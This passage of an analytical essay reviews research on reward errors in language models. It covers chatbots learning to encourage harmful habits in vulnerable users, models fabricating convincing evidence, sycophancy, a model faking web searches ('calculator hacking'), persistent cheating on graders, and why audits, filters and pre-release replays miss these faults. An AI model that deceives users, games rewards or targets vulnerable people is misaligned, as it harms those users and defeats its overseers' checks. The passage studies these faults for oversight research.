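In the first experiments every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is implausible for therapy, where many people value hard truths. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into vulnerable users, who approved of replies that encouraged their habit, and others who did not. The chatbot also received background notes on each user, like those a memory feature might store. The notes described vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

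Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and to give the rest appropriate advice. Training favours this because it raises the average rating. Suppose an encouraging reply raises a vulnerable user's rating by g points and lowers anyone else's by l points. If the chatbot cannot tell users apart, encouragement raises the average only if 0.02g is greater than 0.98l, so the gain has to be more than 49 times the loss. If it can tell them apart, any gain is enough, because it can keep its usual reply for everyone else.

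To test whether the chatbot relied on the word "gullible" to identify vulnerable users, Williams and colleagues made the users' favourite colour the only difference in the notes. The chatbot learned to target vulnerable users even faster. In another check, both types of user started with identical messages, so the chatbot had to infer the type from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others.

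In these checks, however, half the users were vulnerable, and by the arithmetic above, a chatbot that guesses does much better when the groups are equal in size. The evidence for targeting when only 2 per cent of users are vulnerable comes from the version with revealing notes. A released chatbot with a long memory of its users may have equally good clues, but nobody has shown this.

### How the harm raises the average

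Suppose a developer tests a new version on 10,000 people, 200 of whom are vulnerable and are harmed by it. The old version had 60 per cent approval among both the vulnerable users and the rest. With the new version, approval among the vulnerable users rises to 95 per cent and nobody else's opinion changes. Those 70 extra approvals raise overall approval to 60.7 per cent, so the developer sees a small improvement that comes entirely from the people being harmed.

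A bigger test would not reveal the harm. If the old version also had 10,000 testers, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points, so a gap of 0.7 points could easily be chance. With a million testers for each version, the standard error falls to 0.07 points, and the developer can be almost certain that users prefer the new version on average, which is true. Separate figures for the 200 would show a jump of 35 points, but the developer would need to know which 200 people to look at and then be suspicious of their satisfaction.

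Public tests were not much more useful for detecting the harm. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two existing tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained only on users who rewarded harm. The therapy model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored no differently from the original model. General tests contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

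### Repairs that hid the fault

One of the two repairs Williams and colleagues tried was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm in simulated therapy, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data. It did improve scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the repair had worked.

The other was a filter in which another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training, regardless of the user's rating. Williams and colleagues tried four versions, including one that followed written principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

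In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user would eventually discover a false booking, but might never suspect that the chatbot raised the weather because a tool had failed. This is a small case of the co-adaptation that Wang and colleagues describe. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed.

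### When raters cannot tell

An outside reader would see at once that the pharmacist got terrible advice. A second kind of silent failure occurs when careful raters also mistake a bad answer for a good one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this, but later researchers have found serious problems with the experiment.

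Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. For the questions, they used two learned reward models: a general one based on preferences from the public website Chatbot Arena, and one built for the task. The programming reward depended only on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly rely on a few simple tests of their own.

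They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training. Readers had three minutes per answer, with the story in front of them, and programmers had ten. Both earned more for correct judgements. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it had a large effect on the people judging them:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
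|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

When the question-answering model was trained with the task-specific reward model, readers choosing between two answers were right less than half the time. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the evaluators' errors, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it. The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others.

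Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and disagreed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the program cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88 per cent of examples the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model received none of the story. Training therefore could not teach the model to answer correctly, and it could raise its score only by making its answers sound correct.

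Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the full stories, a newer language model and a prompt to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent and the reward hacking disappeared. The reward hacking was also absent when they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, although accuracy then stayed close to chance. The original result therefore depends on more than one detail of the set-up. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

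In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They left the story out of the reward model's input to imitate raters who have no time to read it.

The critique is right about the main claim, because the experiment does not show that standard training on paid raters' preferences teaches models to mislead. But the experiment's human results do show how badly people can judge a model trained on a signal that cannot distinguish true answers from false ones. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often. Users of real chatbots often cannot check an answer either. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general danger, and say that training on user feedback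 has already caused this problem in released products.

### Whether people prefer to hear that they are right

Williams and colleagues wrote their simulated users to be vulnerable, but experiments on real people suggest that a preference for being agreed with is not limited to a gullible minority.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot, about as agreeable as commercial models, or a less agreeable one. Those who used the sycophantic one were afterwards about 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted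 it more and were more inclined to use it again. In an earlier preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), people rated the sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher.

The effects persisted when Cheng and colleagues controlled for personality, age and attitudes to AI. In a related experiment with written scenarios, telling people that the advice came from an AI made no detectable difference. The study measured intentions right after one conversation, so it cannot show whether anyone's relationships suffered. But it does show that ratings rose as judgement got worse across a broad sample of American adults.

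People also choose the agreeable chatbot when they can compare it with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

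A third set of results is more mixed. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and tested how well each version kept to correct answers when a user pushed back. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6 per cent and the most sycophantic version 8.7 per cent. About 400 people then discussed policy questions or revised emails with one of the versions. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but didn't rate the sycophantic versions any higher than the ordinary one. Email quality and how often people changed their opinions did not differ detectably between versions.

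With only about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed small differences. Still, their result suggests that user ratings give a developer little reason to make today's models more sycophantic. It also suggests that correcting sycophancy would lower ratings, and a company that treats falling ratings as failure may undo the correction.

### How far the replies go

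The most obvious objection to the study by Williams and colleagues is that its users were simulated. A language model told to play a gullible person rewards encouragement far more consistently than a real person who seldom rates anything. Williams and colleagues also admit that some of the settings are contrived, since the booking tool always fails and harmful choices lead to good experiences. They say they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does, and that repeating the training on real people would be expensive and perhaps unethical.

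That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it means the 2 per cent result cannot be used to predict how common targeting is in released models. Williams and colleagues also cited Wen and colleagues' study as evidence from real people, but that evidence is now much weaker, partly because of Carroll's own work on the critique. Cheng and colleagues' results partly replace it. They confirm that real people reward replies that worsen their judgement, but not that a model learns to pick out the people who do so most.

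Another counterargument is that companies, like OpenAI with GPT-4o, do not train on user approval alone. Adding other signals helps if one of them can detect the harm. Suppose an encouraging reply gains 4 points from a vulnerable user and loses 2 on a safety score, with user ratings given a fifth of the weight and the safety score the rest. The reply then loses 0.8 points overall, but if the safety score misses the problem, it gains 0.8 points instead. A mixture of signals would probably have stopped the advice to the pharmacist, but might well have allowed the doubts about New York's weather.

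A small group's feedback can affect a model even when most feedback comes from other users. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to make a model repeat false information to others. Unlike vulnerable users, those users were trying to corrupt the model, but the training process receives only ratings, so it cannot distinguish the two groups by motive.

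The strongest reply is that developers can look for harm without asking users whether they are satisfied. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends tests that Google had used on Gemini 3 Pro, measures whether conversations change people's beliefs and the decisions they make when something real is at stake. It covers health, finance and public policy in three countries, and separately records how often the model uses manipulative tactics. A test like this could have detected the harm in the advice setting, where the chatbot succeeded by changing what people did. It would still need to include enough vulnerable people, or report on them separately, because an average change in belief can hide effects on a small group, just as an average rating can.

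Auditors can also examine the model itself. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a replica of a model that four teams had investigated, so that others could practise on it. The model is trained to exploit reward model errors and hide that it does so. But methods that find a deliberately built fault may not find an accidental one. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity and had been almost perfect at spotting a model trained to sabotage code on cue. It did little better than guessing on their own misleading models.

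Reading conversations is simpler, and AI judges can do some of it at scale, but finding the harm depends heavily on which conversations auditors read. If 1 conversation in 100 is about a personal problem and 2 per cent of those involve a vulnerable user, the harm appears in 1 conversation in 5,000. An auditor who reads 100 conversations at random has a 98 per cent chance of missing it. One who reads 100 conversations about personal problems has an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, but must still recognise it despite the user's thumbs-up.

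## Goblins in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5: a reward error that took months to trace

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. A simple text search could find this fault, whereas finding manipulation in a chatbot's conversations takes judgement. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, attributes the habit to one reward signal and describes the comparison that identified it, which is more than the company published about GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI found the cause about four months after the first clear sighting, and by then it was already training the next model with the same fault.

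### A small rise in November

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started earlier.

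The numbers did not look especially alarming at the time. That was a reasonable judgement about harm, since a stray goblin barely affects the reader and a rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare. But a small symptom can come from a large error in the reward, and it can grow in later models. OpenAI describes no search for the cause at this stage.

Detection also involved some luck. Users had complained about the model's tone, and the goblins came up only because one employee had noticed and mentioned them.

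### Tracing the habit to one reward

With GPT-5.4, in early 2026, staff and users saw a bigger rise in mentions of the creatures. This time OpenAI looked at where in ChatGPT's traffic they appeared. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the system prompt for one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be a playful and wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin".

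Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses shows how large the difference was:

- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
- all other traffic: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34

Goblins therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. A trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. Part of the gap could come from the Nerdy prompt, which includes an instruction to be whimsical, and from Nerdy's users, who may talk more about fantasy games. But goblins had also become more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that taught models to adopt a personality.

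OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to audit responses that models had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, the audit compared the scores that reward signals had given to responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores for responses containing neither. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It scored the responses with either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

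A reward with no bias towards goblins would favour them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the score difference, but the smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2 per cent is 21, with the reward favouring the creatures in 16. If the datasets were independent, an unbiased reward would do that well or better about once in 75 tries, and the same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely. This would be weak evidence if OpenAI had searched dozens of signals for the most suspicious one, but the live traffic had already pointed to the same personality, and the two findings together make a convincing case.

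OpenAI's comparisons of answers to the same task don't show whether the reward favoured the word itself or a playful style that tends to include it, because they control for subject but not for style. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again, but it reports no such test. The right repair depends on the result, because a reward for playfulness in general would probably produce a new verbal tic once the goblins were gone.

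### How the habit spread to other personalities

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. To see whether the habit was spreading during training, the company tracked how often the words appeared with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate under Nerdy had doubled from 78 to 156 mentions per 10,000 responses, the rate elsewhere would have risen from about 1 to 2. The same network weights produce every personality, so adjusting them to make a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under all of them.

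Reusing model outputs gave the habit another way to spread. Developers often use responses that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the text it is given. Once the reward had made goblins more common, more of them ended up in these examples, and a model trained on the examples became even more likely to write about goblins. Developers could then use its responses as the next set of examples, and a model could learn the habit by imitation alone, without the reward.

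When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 could therefore have learned the habit from this data, but OpenAI reports no comparison between models trained with and without those examples, so it is unclear how much of the habit came from them.

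Experiments prompted by the case suggest that the order of training matters too. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught small models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under others. A model that learned the habit under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 56.0 per cent of its answers with that prompt and 39.4 per cent with other prompts. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, much like Nerdy, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, with a gap of 62 percentage points between it and the others.

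That seems to contradict OpenAI's account, in which a habit learned under the Nerdy persona spread far beyond it. But when a model had already learned to mention goblins without any system prompt, further goblin training under persona prompts left an average gap of only 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 for models without that history. Earlier training on a different behaviour could also make the habit spread more widely, though less consistently. OpenAI's models go through several stages of training, and some of the data already contained goblins, so the habit may have spread further from Nerdy than it would have in a fresh model. Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so their tests make this explanation plausible but don't confirm it.

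### Why GPT-5.5 still had it

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.4's reasoning version mentioned goblins less often after the personality was retired. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it launched without a Nerdy personality. Removing a reward stops it from reinforcing a habit further, but the habit remains in models that have already learned it and in the text they have written.

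Employees noticed the problem as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. Fixing it in training would have meant redoing at least part of the work on a nearly finished model, so OpenAI added a line to the instructions Codex gives the model. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that the line told the model never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The line appeared four times in the source code, according to Exame's *OpenAI se mobiliza para conter interesse espontâneo do ChatGPT por goblins* (2026).

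An instruction works at once and takes little effort to add, which is also why OpenAI began with one when GPT-4o was flattering people. But it covers only products that include it. The leaderboard LMArena used no such instruction and found that GPT-5.5 wrote "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" more often. Exame adds that this happened especially when the model's extended reasoning was off. People who ran the model through OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model control a computer, complained that their assistants kept bringing up goblins. One OpenAI engineer apologised publicly and said he had thought the problem was already fixed.

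An instruction in the prompt may not fully suppress a habit more serious than mentioning goblins. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to accept harmful requests, after which it accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse cut the acceptance rate to 26.2 per cent, but the original model had accepted none. They also used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding problems with a grader it could fool. When a prompt forbade cheating, the trained model still cheated in 53.6 per cent of its answers.

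OpenAI published its account while GPT-5.5 was its newest model, so the account could not show whether the repair held in a model trained afterwards. Outsiders have not shown this either. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to 1 October and found few comparable measurements for the latest releases. By then OpenAI had addressed stock phrases in two of its GPT-6 models, but it gave side-by-side examples, which do not show how often the phrases occur. Outside measurement is also hard because a company can change a model without changing its name. Xiaomi, for instance, replaced one of its models with a less repetitive version three days after release and kept the same name for developers.

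### Success or warning

The goblins are good evidence for iterative deployment in one respect. Users and staff noticed an error that none of OpenAI's ordinary metrics had pointed to. OpenAI then used live traffic to find where it was concentrated, and an audit of training to connect it to a particular reward. OpenAI says the investigation also produced new tools for auditing models and fixing the causes of faults. A harmless error is a low-risk opportunity to build such tools, but OpenAI doesn't describe them, so the best test of their value will be whether it traces the next fault faster.

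The forum post *the goblins are the paperclips* argues that OpenAI noticed the error only because it took the form of a single noun, and that most errors of this kind will instead change formatting, how often a model uses its tools or how confident it sounds. It suggests that a reward given in one setting probably affects behaviour in others much more often than anyone notices. The post offers no data for this, and it unfairly describes the fix as "asking the model nicely", since OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data. But its point about selection is sound, because the errors that developers trace and write about will tend to be the easy ones. Even this error, which was odd enough to become a joke, lasted from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

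### An error with no telltale word

If the Nerdy reward had instead favoured agreeing with users' mistaken assumptions, nobody could have found the problem by searching for particular words. Wu and colleagues point out that counting phrases measures only surface language, while judging sycophancy requires comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. OpenAI would probably have needed another AI model to judge each response.

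A judge that makes mistakes would have made the pattern much harder to see. For example, 7.8 per cent of Nerdy responses might contain the fault and 0.1 per cent of the others, which is the same 78-fold difference. If the judge caught 90 per cent of real cases and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of good responses, it would flag 11.6 per cent of Nerdy responses and 5.1 per cent of the others. The difference would shrink from 78-fold to a little over twofold, and Nerdy would account for 5.5 per cent of the flags instead of 66.7 per cent. The original warning, a 175 per cent rise in the fault, would have been even harder to notice. A rise from 0.1 to 0.275 per cent of responses would have increased the number of flags by only about 3 per cent. With enough traffic OpenAI could measure that increase, but it would have little reason to single it out from the other small changes that come with a new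 model.

Later, the audit and the filter that cleaned the data also sorted training responses by whether they contained the word. Calculator hacking, another reward error in GPT-5.1, appeared in the model's actions rather than its vocabulary, so OpenAI needed a different method to find it.

One alternative is to examine the reward model directly. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at OpenAI in which one language model writes a list of grading criteria and another uses the list to choose between pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning favours lists that lead the second model to make the same choices as the reward model. In a high-scoring list for a reward model trained on the preferences of people similar to ChatGPT's users, concrete content was "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". The same reward model seemed to prefer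 a confident tone and answers that accepted the user's premise. Another reward model, trained to judge the look of web pages, chose a page with broken buttons because its layout was better.

A word search would not have found these preferences, and developers can look for them before release. However, the lists of criteria learned from the first reward model matched its choices only about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A preference that affects very few responses hardly changes that figure, so this method might well have missed the goblins. Sodhi and colleagues also say it is unclear whether editing the criteria and training on them would reliably produce a better model.

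Repair is also harder when a fault has no clear marker. *Post-Training Is Where Models Learn Bad Habits* summarises experiments from *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, 2026), which planted a goblin habit in 5 per cent of a model's training data. Filtering the data or subtracting a penalty from the reward substantially reduced the habit. The researchers then used patterns in a model's internal activity to look for unintended lessons in a real, widely used preference dataset, and found that it rewarded sycophantic answers to certain physics questions. The same kinds of repair reduced this sycophancy only partly, and often not by a statistically significant amount. The summary attributes this to sycophancy combining several features, such as deference and acceptance of a false premise, which leaves no single thing to penalise. Even simple faults were linked to other behaviours.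 Suppressing bold text, for example, also made the model use fewer emojis.

Developers may be able to limit the spread of an error without knowing what it is. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing how the model responds when it has no system prompt. With this penalty, the model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" still mentioned goblins in 61.0 per cent of its answers under that prompt, but in only 4.5 per cent under other prompts. In the coding experiment, a similar penalty cut cheating from 42–55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent and kept most of the gain in accuracy, although the training process included no description of cheating. So far the evidence comes from small models. The method also treats the starting model's behaviour as the standard, so it would preserve any tendency to mention goblins that the model already had.

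## Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 and the replay of real conversations

GPT-5.1 had another fault, which OpenAI could not count with a word search as it could the goblins. The reasoning version of the model sometimes used its web browsing tool as a calculator and then behaved as if it had searched the web, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. For example, if a user asked whether it is cheaper to rent or buy a flat in Leeds, the model could use the tool to divide one remembered price by another, then present the answer as though it had looked up current prices. Even if the division was correct, the user would wrongly believe that the prices were up to date.

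Noticing this requires comparing the answer with a record of the model's tool use, which few users would think to do. OpenAI has since developed a way to look for such faults before release by replaying real conversations with the unreleased model. A retrospective test suggests that this would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. But when calculator hacking increased again in GPT-5.4, the forecast from the replay was 21 times too low.

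### A fault that shrank and came back

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes calculator hacking as a form of reward hacking. Sheahan and Carroll write in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) that the model had learned to invoke search "superficially". That suggests the model was rewarded for using the web tool regardless of what it used it for. This is an inference, because neither publication traces the habit to a particular reward signal the way OpenAI did with the goblins.

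OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about a month after GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5.1 was deceptive in 7.7 per cent of real traffic, and that of GPT-5.2 in 1.6 per cent. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The card gives no separate figure for calculator hacking.

Calculator hacking must have fallen much more steeply than deception overall. According to OpenAI, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the releases it studied. It must therefore have been more common than another behaviour in the study, presenting something as fact when the model's own reasoning indicated that it was untrue, which occurred in about 322 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses. In GPT-5.2, calculator hacking occurred 11 times per 100,000 responses, a drop of more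 than 96%.

The rate rose to 35 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. This was still far below GPT-5.1's rate but more than three times GPT-5.2's. A developer that stopped checking after GPT-5.2 would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

### How the replay works

OpenAI calls its method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

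1. OpenAI takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with a released model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and discards the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next response, in an environment that imitates the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. The team adds any important new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions for the AI graders that will count each kind. The share of replayed responses with a given fault becomes the forecast of its rate after release.
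5. If OpenAI releases the model, the same graders count the same faults in real traffic, and the team compares the results with the forecasts.

For example, if the graders find a fault in 12 of 200,000 replayed responses, the forecast is 6 per 100,000. Finalizing the graders before release matters because a team that could adjust them afterward could make almost any forecast look right.

Most tests before release use prompts that somebody wrote or chose because they were difficult. Such tests can show that a model is capable of a fault, but not how often real users will encounter it. The replay can estimate this because it uses a representative sample of what people actually ask. It can also reveal faults the old model never had, because the new model writes the next response. GPT-5.1 could therefore show calculator hacking in the replay even if the original GPT-5 conversations contained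 none.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour they tracked, eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional reliance, and nine mostly concerned deception, such as claiming to be working in the background. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and Temporary Chats, which people may well choose for subjects they least want recorded.

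### Finding a fault nobody had listed

The team ran its automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release and concluded that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking before the actual release. This is the most important result for correcting reward errors, because a developer could then have fixed the fault before any user encountered it.

However, this is a single success, with a common fault that the researchers already knew about. Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is. The audit found no new kind of misalignment in GPT-5.4's real traffic, and the team concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 responses. That conclusion assumes the audit never misses a fault that appears at least ten times in the sample, but the audit could miss a fault that appears thousands of times if it classifies it as good behaviour.

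An audit also finds only the kind of problem that researchers look for. The researchers here were looking for misaligned behaviour, and they list calculator hacking as the only significant new case in the models they studied. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins more often than its predecessors because of a faulty reward, but a verbal tic is not misalignment. To find reward errors in general, a developer would need to search for any unexplained change in behaviour, which would produce many more false leads.

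### How accurate the forecasts were

Across three releases and 20 categories, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect) with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a fault with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 6.7 or 15 per 100,000.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks. Some faults are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next, so even a crude forecast will get their order roughly right. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and actual rates. Reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast, without the replay, would have given about 0.87.

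Predicting which faults will become more or less common is harder. The researchers compared how well the replay and OpenAI's existing tests did this. The existing tests cover only harmful content and use conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them. In 13 cases, the real rate of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92 per cent), and the existing tests did so in 7 (54 per cent).

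Three of the older tests' six mistakes concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the test conversations on that topic, so the test predicted no change, whereas the replay did detect changes. When the real change was smaller than a factor of 1.5, the replay was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult conversations in 9, so neither did much better than chance.

The hardest baseline to beat was the assumption that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, the replay gave a better forecast than GPT-5.2's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its overall score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI reasonably emphasises the large changes because they matter most for safety, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change. Still, assuming no change has a decisive weakness,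 because it can never warn a developer that a problem will get worse.

These five categories show how much the quality of the GPT-5.4 forecasts varied. All rates are per 100,000 responses:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools or their results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
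| Presenting as fact what its reasoning indicated was untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of false claims about tools more than tripled, and the replay predicted the increase almost exactly. For the last three faults in the table, the replay predicted an improvement, but the model got worse.

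### Forecasts made before and after release

The researchers registered their hypotheses and GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the actual rates until the following day, so the results could not have influenced the forecasts. But the figures in the table come from the April version, which came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

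The March forecasts did not clearly beat either alternative. If the method had no real advantage, the chance of a result at least that good was 64 per cent against unchanged rates and 13 per cent against forecasts from the difficult conversations. For the April forecasts, the chance in the comparison with the difficult conversations was 0.6 per cent, but it rose to 4.7 per cent after the team corrected a mistake that had weakened the forecasts from those conversations. Williams and colleagues write that the result should not count as confirmation. They deserve credit for publishing all three versions, which make the method look less proven than the headline figures of 92 per cent against 54 suggest.

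OpenAI had already used an early version of the replay when it released the model. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534 per cent of the model's outputs would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy, which implies about 47 violations per 100,000. The rate measured after release was 63 per 100,000. The forecast was decent, and unusually specific for a company to publish about its own product.

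According to the card, OpenAI used such estimates mainly to check for serious deterioration, and it concluded that very significant increases in misbehaviour were unlikely. Both calculator hacking and false claims about tools then more than tripled. False claims about tools still affected only about one response in 500, so OpenAI might have released the model even if it had forecast the increase. A forecast prevents harm only if the developer has decided what rate is too high, and the card gives no such limit.

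### Why the replay missed calculator hacking

To find the source of their errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with the same model. The model and the users' messages matched real use, so most of any remaining difference had to come from the artificial environment. They also compared this replay with the earlier one, which used conversations from GPT-5.2's period, to measure the effect of the change in conversations.

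The environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error for calculator hacking. With a perfect imitation of the real product, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated responses with different software from what serves real users, and they say they have since fixed this.

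This is encouraging, because engineers can improve an imitation of the tools more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But calculator hacking is misuse of a tool, so an imperfect imitation may hide it. A developer would not have known before release which forecasts to distrust. The replay suggested that calculator hacking would fall to less than a sixth of GPT-5.2's rate, and a team that believed this would have had good reason to work on something else.

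Imitating tools is even harder for agents, which may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The team therefore used another language model to simulate each tool's results.

The researchers tested how realistic the simulations were on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. A judge model saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge picked wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool results and read-only access to some services. The judge was then wrong 49.5 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

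Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 produced rates of misaligned behaviour close to the real ones. In the same test, GPT-5.5, then unreleased, was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. But the original conversation helps the simulator less when the new model approaches the task very differently. The simulation may therefore be least reliable for an agent that has learned a new way of working, including a new way of cheating.

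### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

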